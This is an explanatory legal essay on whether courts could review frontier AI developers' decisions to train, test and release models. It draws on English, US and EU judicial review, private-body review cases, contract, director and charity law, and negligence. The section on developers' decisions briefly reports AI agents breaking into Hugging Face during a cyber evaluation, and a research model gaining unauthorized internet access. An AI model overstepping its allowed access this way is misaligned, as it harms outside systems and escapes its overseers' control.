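# Judicial review of frontier AI developers' safety decisions

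## What judicial review is, and which decisions by AI developers are at issue

Judicial review is a court's check on whether a decision was lawful, rational and fairly made. It belongs to public law, the rules that govern ministers, councils, regulators and others who hold power on the public's behalf. A prisoner who loses a privilege can ask for it, as can a family whose council refuses a child special schooling. The judge examines how the authority reached its decision but does not decide the matter again.

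Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are not public authorities, but other people's safety may depend on their decisions, such as whether to begin training a new model or release a finished one. Often no specific rule dictates the answer, and the company makes a discretionary safety decision by weighing the evidence and deciding how much risk to accept. This raises the question of whether courts could examine these decisions as they examine a regulator's.

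### Review, merits review and what a court can order

In judicial review, a claimant challenges the way a public body reached its decision rather than "the rights and wrongs of the conclusion reached", according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's guide for England and Wales, *Judicial review*. In merits review, by contrast, a court or tribunal decides afresh what the right answer was.

Suppose a council refuses to pay for a disabled man's night carer. On merits review, a tribunal would hear evidence about his needs and could grant him the carer. On judicial review, a judge would ask whether the council applied the right legal test, read his medical reports and gave him a chance to put his side. If nobody read the reports, the judge sets the refusal aside and the council must decide again. It may lawfully refuse again once it has read them. The Legal Action Group, a British legal charity,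 also distinguishes judicial review from ordinary litigation between private parties, because on review the court supervises a public function.

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Admin Court Judicial Review Guide* (2022) sets out tight limits on the procedure. A claimant needs standing, the legal entitlement to bring the claim, which in England means a "sufficient interest" in the matter. People whose rights the decision directly affects normally have standing, and an organisation with real expertise may have it too if it sues in the public interest. Claimants must start promptly, and within three months at the latest. When they challenge a decision, time runs from the date of the decision, even if they learn of it later. Both sides must disclose the relevant facts and documents, including those that hurt their own case.

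A judge who finds a fault will generally quash the decision, which removes its legal force, and order a remand, which requires the authority to take the decision again lawfully. Judges can substitute their own decision only where the original came from a court or tribunal that made an error of law, and only one answer was open. In claims begun since July 2022, they can postpone the effect of quashing, which helps where stopping something immediately would itself do harm. They can also grant an injunction, which is an order to do something or to stop doing it, or declare the conduct unlawful. There is no general right to damages. A claimant with a valid complaint may still get no remedy, because judges have discretion over remedies and must normally reject a claim if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the error.

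### The grounds of review

English lawyers take their list of grounds for judicial review from a 1984 House of Lords decision, *In re the Council of Civil Service Unions and others*, usually called the GCHQ case. In January 1984 the British government announced that staff at GCHQ, its signals-intelligence agency, could no longer belong to national trade unions. Ministers had not consulted the unions, although consultation on such changes had been settled practice since 1947. Lord Diplock, one of the five judges, grouped the grounds of review into three categories.

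Illegality means that the decision-maker misunderstood or failed to apply the law that regulates the power, as when early cinema-licensing authorities handed their discretion to an outside body. Irrationality means that the decision defies logic or accepted morals so grossly that no sensible person who had considered the question could have reached it. The standard example is a teacher dismissed for having red hair. Procedural impropriety, or procedural unfairness, covers both unfair treatment and the breach of express procedural rules. The ban at GCHQ, which the government imposed without consultation, would ordinarily have been a clear case. The unions still lost, because the government had evidence that advance notice risked provoking the disruption it feared, and the judges held that national security outweighed fairness.

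Irrationality is also called Wednesbury unreasonableness, after the Court of Appeal's decision in *Associated Provincial Picture Houses Ltd v Wednesbury Corporation* (1947). The council of Wednesbury, an English town, had let a cinema open on Sundays on condition that it admitted no children under fifteen, even with an adult. The cinema's owners argued that the condition was unreasonable. Lord Greene set out a two-step test. A court first asks whether the authority considered something it should have ignored, or ignored something it should have considered. If the authority passes, the court can still intervene where the conclusion is "so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could ever have come to it", but proving that "would require something overwhelming". The court upheld the condition because children's welfare was a proper matter for the council to consider, and the judges' own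 views on Sunday cinema were irrelevant.

US courts apply the arbitrary-and-capricious test, which comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, the federal statute on how agencies act. Its classic statement is the US Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). An agency must examine the relevant data and explain its action, including a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". Normally a rule fails if the agency did any of the following:

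- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem";
- gave an explanation that "runs counter to the evidence before the agency";
- reached a view too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of opinion.

The federal road-safety agency had withdrawn a rule requiring automatic seat belts or airbags in new cars because manufacturers planned to comply almost entirely with belts that people could detach and leave off. The agency had not considered requiring airbags alone, and the justices sent the matter back. They described the scope of review as narrow and said that a court must not substitute its judgment for the agency's. Pierce (2026), writing on American administrative law, nonetheless calls this a demanding version of the duty to give reasons. Both descriptions are fair, since the test leaves the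 choice to the agency but sets a high standard for its explanation.

Under the usual formula in European Union law, judges check only whether the procedure was followed, reasons were given and the facts were accurate, and whether there was a "manifest error of assessment" or a misuse of powers. Lexxion's *The Extent of the Discretion of the European Commission* quotes this formula from a case on state subsidies. In 2022 the EU's General Court found manifest errors in the European Commission's classification of titanium dioxide powder as a suspected carcinogen, and annulled the classification. The Court of Justice later upheld the annulment because the Commission's scientific advisers had not examined a relevant factor, the particles' tendency to clump together.

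The English and American tests overlap heavily with the European one. Under each, judges check whether the decision-maker considered the right things and whether its reasons are coherent, but they may not decide which policy is better. Judges can apply these tests more or less strictly, and Chambers' *Public and Administrative Law 2025* (2025) notes that English courts are often slow to criticise technical reasoning.

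### The decisions that developers take

The earliest decision is whether to start or continue a training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Developers once focused on the decision to release a model, but the argument for documentation during training assumes that a model can do damage before any customer uses it.

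Staff may also test a model with its safeguards removed, because a model that refuses dangerous requests shows little of what it could do if someone defeated the refusals. But testing can itself cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. A month later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cited the incident as one of two developments that had shown the growing risks of more capable systems.

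Setting a risk threshold means deciding in advance how much risk is acceptable, or how dangerous a capability may be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) places this choice in the planning stage of risk management and finds no stable scientific consensus behind current practice. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an illustrative threshold, under which a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is unacceptable. No experiment could show that one in ten million is right and one in a million wrong, because the choice depends on a view of how much risk the public should have to bear.

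Someone must then judge which side of the line a model falls on. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI concluded that its model Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown security flaws and develop attacks on many well-defended systems without human direction at each stage. It was the first OpenAI model to reach that level, and the finding triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards. A finding that a model falls below the threshold does not trigger those safeguards, so an outsider would have more reason to contest it.

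The last decisions at issue are whether to release a model, hold it back, or temporarily stop work. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers voiced concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the version "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had grown more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorized behavior. OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

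Buhl and colleagues describe a decision process common in other safety-critical industries. The developer's staff write the safety argument, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and it then goes to the people with authority over the decision, such as the board of directors. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a review before the model moves from one stage to the next. If a court had the power to examine a developer's safety decisions, those made at these reviews would be the natural ones to consider.

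### The papers they leave

Judicial review depends on a record, meaning the documents and reasons on which the decision-maker acted. In State Farm, the Supreme Court refused to supply a justification that the agency had not given, so an authority that keeps poor records tends to lose cases it might have won. AI developers already produce several kinds of document that could serve as a record.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the "Critical" threshold. A system card accompanies a particular model and describes its intended uses and limitations, usually with test results. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers use such documents unevenly and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse a system.

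The safety case comes closest to a statement of reasons. Buhl and colleagues define it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which it will be used. Its four parts are the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The system is assumed to be unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe. A framework covers all of a company's frontier models, while a safety case covers one system and must also justify the framework by explaining why a model below the company's thresholds is safe enough. This explanation is close to the "rational connection" that State Farm requires.

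Critics argue that safety cases can give false assurance because a sound one is so hard to write or check, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work. Safety cases for frontier AI are also still being developed. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

Outside reports may add to the file. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes how four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, assess the company's models, safeguards and monitoring. Protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

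Most of what the public sees about these decisions is material that a company chose to publish. A court would also want internal records of the options staff rejected, the objections they raised, and who overruled them and why, but those records may not exist. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) uses the term "unwitting opacity" for cases in which the people who build and run a system do not think to record how they made their choices.

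### The starting point in law

None of the grounds applies to a developer merely because its decisions matter. Lord Diplock required that the decision-maker's power come from public law, and he contrasted this with arbitration, which rests on private agreement. The American test applies to agency action, and the European formula to the EU's institutions. A company needs no grant of public power to release a model. In English law, however, review may extend to private bodies whose functions are of "a sufficiently public nature", according to Chambers' *Public & Administrative Law & Judicial Review 2026* (2026).

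Even a court willing to review a developer's decisions would find some grounds of review hard to apply. Illegality requires a law that regulates the power. In Wednesbury, the matters that the council had to consider came from the statute that gave it the discretion, and in State Farm the forbidden factors were those that Congress had not intended the agency to consider. Where no statute governs a developer's choice, the nearest substitute is the developer's own safety framework, which it can rewrite. Courts could more easily apply the requirement that reasons fit the evidence, since it needs little beyond a record. A claim could also come too late. If a developer decides in private to start a training run, the three months that English law allows for bringing a claim could expire before any outsider knew of the decision.

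As of early December 2026, no court is known to have applied these grounds to a frontier developer's safety decision, and the pending suits against developers are ordinary civil claims. Legal writing that connects the arbitrary-and-capricious test with AI is mostly about government. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, argue that an agency that relies on a language model to write rules must explain how it chose the model and why it trusts the output. The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* starts with an Arkansas program that cut an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems", and discusses how judges can review agencies that rely on such tools. Cobbe and colleagues drew on English administrative law to recommend that organizations in any sector examine a decision as a whole process, with records at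 each stage, but they expressly did not argue that public-sector standards should apply to private firms.

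## The view that existing law already reaches discretion in private hands

The argument that courts could review a frontier AI developer without new legislation starts from a December 1986 case, in which English judges held that they could review a private committee to which no statute had given any power. About two years earlier, Lord Diplock had said that a reviewable power must come from public law, and the 1986 decision relaxed that requirement. The argument also draws on contract law, where judges now apply the Wednesbury test to some decisions by private companies, and on company and charity law, under which OpenAI has already made promises about safety to two American states.

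### Private bodies with public functions

The Court of Appeal's decision in *R v Panel on Takeovers and Mergers ex parte Datafin plc* (1987), known as Datafin, concerned the Panel on Take-overs and Mergers, a committee that policed company takeovers in the City of London. Datafin and Norton Opax were competing to buy McCorquodale, an English printing company. Datafin complained to the panel that Norton Opax was acting in concert with the Kuwait Investment Office, which had bought about 2.4 million McCorquodale shares at just above Datafin's final price and committed them to Norton Opax's bid. The investment office stood to earn about £350,000 in fees if that bid succeeded and £35,000 if it failed. The panel heard evidence, found no agreement between Norton Opax and the investment office, and dismissed the complaint. Datafin then asked the courts to quash the panel's decision.

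The panel's lawyers argued that courts could review only powers that came from legislation or the Crown's prerogative. The panel had no such powers. It was an unincorporated association of about a dozen members, it had no contracts with the firms it policed, and it did not claim that its code had the force of law. Sir John Donaldson, the presiding judge, wrote that it worked "without visible means of legal support".

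The judges nevertheless held that they could review it. Lord Justice Lloyd accepted that the source of a power usually determines whether a court can review its use, since a body acting under statute is reviewable and a private arbitrator, whose power comes from a contract, is not. Between these extremes, he thought, a court should also look at the nature of the power. If a body exercises public law functions, or its decisions have public law consequences, that may be enough to make it reviewable.

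The panel met the test because the government had chosen to rely on it. The Department of Trade and Industry had left detailed takeover provisions out of its own rules because it thought the panel's code worked better. A firm that broke the code could lose its Stock Exchange membership, and the department could use its statutory powers against offenders. The Bank of England appointed the panel's chairman. Private law also seemed to offer no remedy. At the judges' request, Datafin's counsel tried to draft an ordinary claim against the panel, which Donaldson found "wholly unconvincing".

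Parts of this reasoning apply well to a frontier developer. The panel had argued that courts should leave self-regulating bodies alone, and Lloyd replied that having such power and no outside regulator made a body more suitable for review. Donaldson asked what would happen if the panel misused its powers. He accepted that Parliament could step in, but asked how long that would take and who would help the people affected in the meantime. One could ask the same questions about a company that decides alone whether a model is safe enough to release.

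### The Jockey Club and the tortoise

Later judges added the "but for" test, under which they consider whether government would do the job itself if the private body did not exist. In 1991 a judge refused to review the Football Association partly because he thought a television company would be more likely than the state to take over English football.

The Jockey Club, which then controlled British horse racing, had a better case for counting as public, but the court still declined to review its decision. Its disciplinary committee had disqualified the Aga Khan's filly Aliysa from a race she won in 1989, after her urine showed traces of camphor. *RSM Semi-Final Respondent E-Bundle* (Sanders and Tidmarsh, 2025) reproduces much of the 1992 appeal judgment for a mock hearing on a similar point. Sir Thomas Bingham was willing to accept that, without the club, government would probably have to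 create a public body to regulate racing. He still refused review because the club's powers came from its agreements with owners and trainers, and government had never made the club part of a government system. Lord Justice Hoffmann, who doubted that government would step in, held that power over a substantial area of the economy does not make a body public. He added that courts should not make up for gaps in private law's control of such bodies "by pretending that they are organs of government".

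The Aga Khan, however, had another remedy. His contract obliged the club to discipline him fairly, and he could have sued under it for a declaration or an injunction. Bingham expressly left open the position of a claimant with no contract. That is probably the best opening for a claim against a frontier developer, because most people a dangerous model could hurt have no contract with the company that made it.

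Lower courts have followed the decision without much enthusiasm. In the High Court's *Mullins v The Appeal Board of the Jockey Club* (2005), one judge refused permission on the papers because the Aga Khan's case bound him, but sympathised with the argument for reconsidering it. Another judge let the claim go forward, but it failed.

Judges can also review a private body's decision in much the same way through an ordinary private claim. In the High Court's *Bradley v The Jockey Club* (2004), a retired jockey sued over a long disqualification. Mr Justice Richards asked whether the club had stayed within lawful limits, not what penalty he would have chosen, and the claim failed. But judges developed this supervisory role for people whom a governing body had shut out of their trade, and extending it to people who fear a developer's product but have no relationship with the developer would be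 a large step.

In 2025 the Court of Appeal considered Datafin again in a case brought by the news organisation Tortoise Media. During the Conservative Party's 2022 leadership election, which would in practice decide who became prime minister, Tortoise signed up a pet tortoise, two foreign nationals and an invented person as party members. It then asked the party how it checked who could vote. The party refused to answer, saying it was a private body, and Tortoise sought judicial review.

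The Court of Appeal rejected the claim in *Tortoise Media Limited v Conservative and Unionist Party* (2025). Lord Justice Singh held that electing a party leader is always a private act, and that indirect consequences for the public do "not transform a private act into a public one". He read *Datafin* narrowly, noting that Lloyd had written of public *law* consequences, which are much rarer than consequences for the public, and that the panel had been a regulator with statutory powers behind it. Strictly, the main issue was whether the party was exercising a public function under the Human Rights Act. That is a separate question from whether judicial review is available, although the answers are usually the same. Trueblood's *An Injustice in the Law of Information Rights* (2025) argues against the court's approach.

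Singh also thought that courts should not put limits on political parties that Parliament had chosen not to impose. That reason concerns the freedom of political life and has little force for a technology company. His point about consequences is harder to dismiss, since the whole case for reviewing a developer rests on what its decisions may do to other people.

### How a developer fares under these tests

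Under the source test a developer escapes review, because nobody has granted it a public power.

The nature of the power gives the claimant limited help. Donaldson distinguished two meanings of self-regulation. A person may voluntarily live by stated principles, or a group may use its collective power to force itself and others to obey a code. The panel did the latter. A developer that writes a safety framework is closer to the person with principles, because the framework governs only its own conduct. An industry body would be more like the panel if it set common risk thresholds and could punish companies that crossed them. A single developer comes closest to regulating others when it decides who may use a restricted model. In an earlier Jockey Club case, one judge compared allocating racing fixtures to a statutory licensing power and said he would have reviewed such decisions if precedent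 had allowed it.

The result of the "but for" test depends heavily on how the function is described. If a developer closed, no government would feel obliged to replace its chatbot. But if every developer stopped testing its models for dangerous capabilities, governments might well create a body to do it. A claimant would therefore describe the function as safety testing. However, Bingham accepted an equally strong argument about the regulation of racing and still refused review.

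The claimant most needs evidence that government chose to rely on the companies. The nearest thing to it is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made in May 2024 at a Seoul summit hosted by the British and South Korean governments. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. A claimant could argue that ministers had decided to govern frontier AI through the companies' own policies, as an earlier government had decided to govern takeovers through the panel. But the comparison is weak because the commitments are voluntary and no British department has powers to punish a company for breaking them. The wording of the test leaves a judge some freedom, and Administrative Law Matters' *Datafin Redux* points out how little guidance there is on what "public" means, but the decisions since 1987 suggest that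 a judge would refuse review.

Even a claimant who persuaded a court to review a developer's decision might gain little. Datafin itself lost, because the judges saw nothing wrong with the panel's decision. Donaldson expected courts to let the panel's decisions take their course and to correct errors afterwards by declaration, since thousands of investors would be trading in reliance on them. He also gave the panel considerable latitude in interpreting its own rules, which it was free to rewrite. Developers would ask for the same latitude with their safety frameworks. The case for waiting is weaker for AI, though. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, nobody can recall the copies, and a declaration months later would help little.

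### State action in the United States

American law is even less favourable. The Administrative Procedure Act covers only government agencies, so a claimant against a private company would have to rely on the Constitution, which restrains private parties only when their conduct counts as "state action".

In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), Catherine Jackson argued that a privately owned electricity company in Pennsylvania should have given her notice and a hearing before cutting off her supply for non-payment. The state regulated the company closely, and the company had a near-monopoly. The US Supreme Court held that neither fact made the disconnection an act of the state. Jackson needed to show either that the state was closely connected to the particular decision she was challenging or that the company was exercising a power "traditionally exclusively reserved to the State". Supplying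 electricity was not such a power.

The justices applied the same test in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). New York City had designated a private nonprofit to run the public-access channels on Manhattan's cable system. Two producers sued under the First Amendment after the nonprofit suspended them over a film that criticised it. They lost by five votes to four. The majority wrote that very few functions qualify, such as running elections, and that serving the public good is not enough.

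Under the English "but for" test, a judge considers what government would do if the private body did not exist, so the test can cover new activities. Under the American test in Halleck, a judge considers what government alone has traditionally done, and no government has a long and exclusive history of deciding whether to release language models. An American court can also find state action where government compels a private decision or takes part in it. But if officials ordered a company to release a model, the claimant's real complaint would be about the officials.

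### Decisions under a contract

Under contract law, courts can review an ordinary company's decision on public law grounds, which they mostly refuse to do in the public-function cases. Renford Braganza, the chief engineer of an oil tanker that BP managed, disappeared in the mid-North Atlantic one night in May 2009. His contract provided death benefits unless, in the company's opinion, he had died through his own wilful act. BP set up an inquiry to see whether it could improve its systems. The investigators thought suicide was the most likely explanation, and a manager adopted that view without making further inquiries. BP refused to pay, and Braganza's widow sued.

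Braganza's widow won by three votes to two in the UK Supreme Court's *Braganza v BP Shipping Limited and another* (2015). The majority held that the judge should not take the decision in the company's place, but that an implied term in the contract required BP to decide rationally, in good faith and consistently with the contract's purpose. Lady Hale applied both steps of the Wednesbury test, so a court could examine what the company had considered as well as the conclusion it reached. Suicide is so improbable that BP's manager needed cogent evidence before finding that Braganza had killed himself. He had not weighed the inquiry's reasons, which the majority called "straws in the wind", against Braganza's normal behaviour beforehand, his concern about the weather or his Roman Catholic faith. The two dissenting judges accepted the same standard but thought BP had met it.

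Public lawyers have taken an interest in Lady Hale's justification, which was that BP had a conflict of interest, since it would save money by finding suicide, and was far more powerful than its employee. Varuhas (2017), in *Judicial Review beyond Administrative Law*, argues that the judges implied the term to prevent abuse of power, whatever the parties had intended, and that this reason would probably support the same term wherever a contract gives one side a power to decide. Frontier developers also have a conflict of interest, because they profit from the releases whose safety they judge. If preventing abuse of private power is a proper concern for judges, it seems odd that the protection should depend on having a contract.

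English courts have nevertheless moved the other way since 2015, as Travers Smith's *Braganza 10 years on*, a law firm's survey of the case law, shows:

- The duty does not apply to an absolute right. A bank that could call in a loan on three months' notice did not have to justify doing so, and a party with an unqualified right to end a commercial contract could use it as it liked.
- Between commercial parties, judges have been wary of examining how a decision was made. In a 2016 dispute over a $250 million financing between Lehman Brothers and ExxonMobil, the court refused to apply that step, although some later judges have been readier to do so.
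- A decision-maker may prefer its own interests. In 2025 a court held that a lender forcing the sale of an asset did not have to balance its interests against the borrower's.

Claimants still win occasionally. In 2017 a court ruled against a company whose board had used a technicality to refuse shares to people who held options to buy them.

A more basic difficulty is that usually no contract governs a release decision. Developers have contractual discretion over individual customers, for instance to suspend an account on safety grounds. A security researcher who lost access that way might invoke Braganza and ask what evidence the company had considered. But this claimant wants fewer restrictions on the model, whereas people harmed by its misuse are usually strangers to the contract, and the implied term benefits only the parties. The Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets outsiders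 enforce a term that the parties meant them to enforce, but companies can exclude it and commonly do.

A developer could change this by promising a government or an insurer that it would release a model only if, in its own opinion, the risk was acceptable. BP's contract gave BP a similar power to form an opinion, and the government or insurer could ask a court to check that the developer had formed its opinion rationally.

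### Fair procedure in California

California's courts have imposed duties of fairness on powerful private organisations without relying on a contract or on state action. In *James v. Marinship* (1944), the Boilermakers' union controlled hiring at a wartime shipyard near San Francisco and confined Black workers to an auxiliary lodge with inferior rights. Joseph James, a Black welder, sued, and the California Supreme Court held that a union with that much control over jobs could not arbitrarily deny people full membership.

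The same court extended the idea to business in *Potvin v. Metropolitan Life Insurance* (2000). The insurer had removed Louis Potvin, an obstetrician, from its lists of approved doctors without giving a reason, as his contract allowed. By four votes to three, the justices held that he was entitled to a fair procedure if the insurer was so powerful that removal would significantly impair an ordinary, competent doctor's ability to practise in the area. The decision must then be substantively rational as well as procedurally fair, requirements similar to the English grounds of irrationality and procedural unfairness. The court applied the doctrine as recently as 2023, in *Boermeester v. Carry*, to a private university that had expelled a student, though it did not require a live hearing with cross-examination.

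In these California cases, judges attached public-style duties to private power because of its size, which Hoffmann thought they should not do. Several leading AI developers have their headquarters in the state, so the doctrine could matter to them. If one model became essential to a trade, a firm that lost access to it might claim a right to notice and reasons. But the doctrine has protected people such as James, Potvin and the student, who had each lost a place, or the means of earning a living, through a decision aimed at them. A resident who fears that a new model will help someone build a weapon has lost nothing of that kind, and a release is not a decision about any particular person. A court that let such a resident sue would be creating a new right with only a distant basis in Marinship.

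### What directors owe

Courts can enforce the legal duties that a developer's directors owe in running the company. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts apply the business judgment rule, presuming that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. If the claimant cannot rebut this presumption, the decision stands as long as it had some rational business purpose.

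A claimant can rebut the business judgment rule's presumption by proving a conflict of interest, bad faith or gross negligence in gathering information. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union had approved the company's sale after a two-hour meeting and a twenty-minute oral presentation, without seeing the agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court held them liable because they had not informed themselves. The reasoning resembles judicial review of an administrative record, and a board that approved a risky model without reading the test results would be open to the same criticism. In 1986, Delaware's legislature responded by letting companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, which reduced the threat of personal liability.

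The duty to monitor comes from *In re Caremark* (1996), which concerned a health-care company that had paid about $250 million after an investigation into payments to doctors. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings problems to their attention. The Delaware Supreme Court later said that directors are liable if they utterly fail to set one up, or if they have one and consciously fail to watch it. Such claims are hard to win, but courts have more recently let some proceed in safety cases. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream had killed three people, and the board had no committee or regular process for food safety. The court let the shareholders' claim proceed because food safety was critical to the company's business. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX, after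 two crashes had killed 346 people.

Model safety is surely as central to a company whose main product might be dangerous as listeria control is to an ice cream maker. Directors of a frontier developer would be unwise to have no system for reporting dangerous test results to them, or to ignore those results. But a board that receives the results, discusses them and accepts the risk has met its duty to monitor. In 2009 a Delaware judge dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors should have foreseen the losses on subprime mortgages, because that duty does not make directors liable for misjudging a business risk. Review under the duty therefore concerns how the board handled the risk more than whether the model was safe, and a careful decision to release an unsafe model might survive it.

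These duties are also owed to the company. Shareholders sue on its behalf, and any damages go back to it. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit and the interests of people whom the company materially affects. Delaware's statute gives those people no claim of their own. Only holders of at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balance, with a lower threshold for some listed companies. A director's decision satisfies the duty if it was informed and disinterested and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve", a condition that resembles Lord Greene's test for unreasonable decisions by public authorities.

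### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

OpenAI is a special case because it began as a nonprofit, and state attorneys general enforce charitable purposes on the public's behalf. It needed Delaware and California not to oppose its plan to restructure as a more conventional business. Delaware News (2025), the state's official news service, reports that OpenAI dropped a proposal to end the nonprofit's control over its business after the two attorneys general intervened. OpenAI made its commitments to California in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (27 October 2025), which Attorney General Rob Bonta signed for the people of the state. Delaware's Attorney General, Kathleen Jennings, set out the company's commitments to her state in a Statement of No Objection. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that the deal also settled Bonta's investigation of the company,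 and that experts and advocates still had concerns.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had opposed the restructuring, counts twenty concessions. It thinks the most important is that, when making safety and security decisions, the new corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In effect this is a rule about relevant considerations, like the first step in Wednesbury. If board minutes showed that directors had approved a release because a competitor was about to launch, an attorney general could argue that they had considered something they had promised to ignore.

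The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that, according to the Delaware statement, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can also stop the release of a new product. Weissman, a critic quoted in the article, calls the nonprofit's control "illusory" because no one has seen it impose its values on the business. The committee's power is discretionary, so the statement does not promise that the committee will use it.

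The two attorneys general are responsible for enforcement. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* says that nonprofit directors must report to their offices twice a year and senior people at the corporation every quarter, and that the nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before any restriction of its governance rights. The attorneys general have reserved the right to go to court if a dispute arises. Both have said publicly that they are willing to act, and Not For Private Gain quotes Jennings as "not shy to go into the courtroom". A court could order OpenAI to keep its promises, and the regular reports should help the attorneys general judge when to seek such an order.

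Members of the public have no such right. California law allows the attorney general to authorise a private person to sue over a breach of charitable trust, but someone who thinks the state has been too lenient mostly has to persuade the attorney general or wait for an election. The mission is also so broad that directors accused of racing a competitor could answer that humanity benefits when a careful company stays ahead, and a judge would struggle to reject that answer as irrational. The promise covers what directors consider, so it may not apply to a release that executives approve without the board. It binds only OpenAI, because no other developer was asking the two states for permission to restructure a charity.

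### How far each line goes for a deployment decision

Suppose a developer's testers conclude that a new model has crossed a danger threshold in the company's safety framework, and executives release it anyway on weak evidence that the safeguards will hold. Who could challenge that decision in court, on what grounds, and when?

A campaign group in London could seek judicial review of a developer's safety decision, citing Datafin and arguing that nobody in its position has a contract with the developer and that Bingham left such cases open. A judge would probably refuse permission, because the developer does not regulate anyone and the government has not put statutory powers behind the developer's framework. The developer would add that injured people can already sue in negligence and nuisance. To succeed, the group would need an appeal court to treat the danger itself as the public element,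 which the Court of Appeal refused to do in 2025. In the United States, a similar claim would fail at the outset because there is no state action.

A customer could rely on Braganza if the release involved a discretion under the customer's own contract, which would be unusual. A Californian firm that lost access to the model could ask for a fair procedure, but its complaint would be about its exclusion, not the danger.

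Shareholders could ask whether the board had a system for hearing the testers' warning and how it responded. Delaware law also lets them inspect some company records if they have a proper purpose, so they might obtain documents outsiders never see. But they would most likely sue after an accident had cost the company money, and a board that had discussed the warning would have a strong defence.

If the developer were OpenAI, Attorney General Bonta or Jennings could go further. Either could demand an explanation and, if the board had taken part in the decision, ask a court whether its members had considered anything other than the mission. In principle, they could do this before anyone was hurt. This is the only existing way someone acting for the public could plausibly get a judge to examine the reasons for a release, and it depends on an agreement OpenAI made to secure its restructuring.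 Extending it to every developer would take legislation.

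## The view that ordinary lawsuits already put safety decisions before judges

The attorneys general who can hold OpenAI to the promises it made in 2025 can also sue it, or any other developer, under laws that apply to every business. As the American privacy group EPIC wrote in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, "No law has an AI exemption." In these cases, the plaintiff doesn't have to show that the developer holds public power or has broken a contract. People who think ordinary lawsuits suffice argue that a court cannot decide whether a company was careless, or misled the public about how careful it was, without examining its safety decisions.

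Public officials, nonprofits and bereaved relatives have sued AI developers. As of early December 2026, no publicly reported ruling has decided whether a frontier developer's safety decision was reasonable, so this view has to rest on what the law requires and how courts have applied it to other industries.

### Reasonable care

To win in negligence, a claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused them harm. The best-known account of reasonable care comes from an American appeal judge, Learned Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while the man who should have been aboard was ashore. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P) and the size of the resulting loss (L). Leaving out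 the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Suppose a developer could spend $2 million to better isolate its test computers, cutting the chance of its models breaking into another company's systems from 3% to 1%. If a break-in would cost its victims $500 million, the spending would prevent an average loss of $10 million, and a developer that refused to spend it would be negligent. American judges usually tell jurors to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done rather than giving them this formula, but that question involves much the same trade-off.

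A judge reviewing an agency's decision under State Farm would ask whether the agency had considered better isolation and had a coherent reason for rejecting it, whereas a jury in a negligence case decides for itself whether rejecting it was reasonable. A developer can therefore lose despite a well-argued safety case, or win without having considered the question if its conduct was careful enough. The jury's task is closer to merits review than to judicial review, although a verdict usually awards money and does not overturn the decision.

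A developer cannot rely entirely on its competitors' practices as a defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a gale off New Jersey because they had no working radios to receive storm warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

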